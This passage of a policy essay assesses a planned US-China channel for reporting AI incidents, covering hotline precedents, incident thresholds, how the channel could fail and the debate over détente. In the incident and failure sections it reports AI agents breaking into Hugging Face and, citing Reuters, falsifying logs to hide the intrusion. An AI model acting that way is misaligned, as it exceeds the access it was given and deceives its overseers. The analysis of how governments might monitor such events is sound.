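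The Cold War precedents show that such measures can last but can do little. The 1963 hotline led to two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the link to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but never admitted the interference. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, which was easy because such arrangements are voluntary. Lonergan thinks even a breach of this kind can be useful, because a change in a rival's usual behaviour may be an early warning of something worse.

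By this standard, critics are wrong to fault the summits for not slowing the race. Washington wasn't naive to agree to a channel with a government it distrusts, because it loses very little if Beijing never uses it, but relying on the channel to do what it can't would be dangerous.

### What would count as an incident

The White House didn't say which agencies would run the channel or what would trigger its use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what notice each side would give the other. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents that run out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

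VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what the threshold might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought anything involving nuclear command should be reported quickly to both leaders.

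The threshold matters in practice. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July would have met Triolo's test if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's, because it did little damage. The false intelligence report during the Iran war would have met neither test, because no agent broke into anything and nothing stopped working, yet it may have been the most dangerous of these events. A good definition would have to include mistakes inside a government's own systems, which are the ones it least wants to admit to a rival.

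Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report what it doesn't know. Each would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents to it, then agree with the other government on a threshold, and then employ technical staff to handle the messages. A California law passed in 2025 gave developers 15 days to report most serious accidents to the state. That is reasonable for an inquiry but too slow for a crisis, when a government might have only hours to explain an attack.

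### How the channel could fail

The company might be slow, or its records might be wrong. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that passed on a company's account in good faith could then appear to have lied.

Silence could also mislead. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company and no warning arrives. Chinese officials initially see a 20 percent chance that the attack was deliberate, and assume that a deliberate attacker would never report it. If they believe that an innocent American government would get a warning through nine times out of ten, the silence raises their estimate to 71 percent.

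But a warning has to pass through several steps. There might be a 50 percent chance that the company tells Washington in time, a 60 percent chance that Washington passes the warning on, and an 80 percent chance that it reaches somebody in Beijing who can act. An innocent government's warning would then get through only 24 percent of the time, and silence should raise the suspicion only to about 25 percent. The same channel can therefore calm a crisis or make it worse, depending on whether the officials at each end know how unreliable it is. Regular drills would help them learn this without revealing secrets about anyone's models.

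A government that had launched a deliberate attack might also use the channel to call it an accident. If an attacker would send such a message as readily as an innocent government, the message is worth nothing without evidence, such as records the other side can examine. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and it is hard to protect that information while opening those records to the other side.

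Beijing might also not answer a call in a crisis. In August 2022 China cancelled several military contacts with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The following February, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister. Beijing has often treated contact as a favour to withdraw when it is angry, and it will be angriest in a crisis. The memorandum on military crisis communications might change that habit, but as of September the two sides had only agreed to sign it.

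The AI channel is also vulnerable because its managers, Bessent and He, run the trade negotiations too. UDN reports that the two sides were preparing the November session within the same framework. Both men have direct access to their presidents, which officials in Geneva lacked, but if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could collapse too. The officers who ran the Incidents at Sea Agreement kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan partly because their work belonged to the two navies and was separate from trade policy.

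### Détente, a ceiling or a show

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who already speak of a "fragile US-China detente". The best argument for using that term is that the two governments have begun to build routines below the presidential level. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make the calm last. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

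Others see the summits mainly as theatre. Reuters quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, who thinks the party's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, says the United States has gained nothing strategically. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) left open whether the meeting with Putin was a turning point or a quickly forgotten photo opportunity. The critics have a good case on trade, where Washington wanted purchases and got few. Their case on AI is weaker, because the Americans proposed the channel and it would protect them from Chinese accidents as much as it would protect China from American ones.

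Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. China trails in AI but is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to accept limits. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) were more hopeful before the summit, writing in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about.

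McGuire's view fits the evidence best for now. The written agreements are all ones that two distrustful rivals could accept, and only one side's statements support anything more ambitious, such as shared testing methods or keeping humans in military decisions. This limit on cooperation may not be permanent. It depends on how much both governments currently value the lead in AI and how seriously they take the danger, and a bad accident or a change in the size of the lead could alter either.

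The military understanding risks creating the false comfort that critics fear. A vague promise that nobody can check might persuade people in both countries that the problem of autonomous weapons is being dealt with. The incident channel is less risky, as long as nobody mistakes an agreement to create it for a working system with staff, rules and a record of use.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Congress is growing less patient, and one senator has introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. Denying the Soviet Union that status damaged the détente of the 1970s. If the truce lapses, the AI channel will face its first serious test, as Beijing and Washington decide whether to keep it open during a trade dispute.
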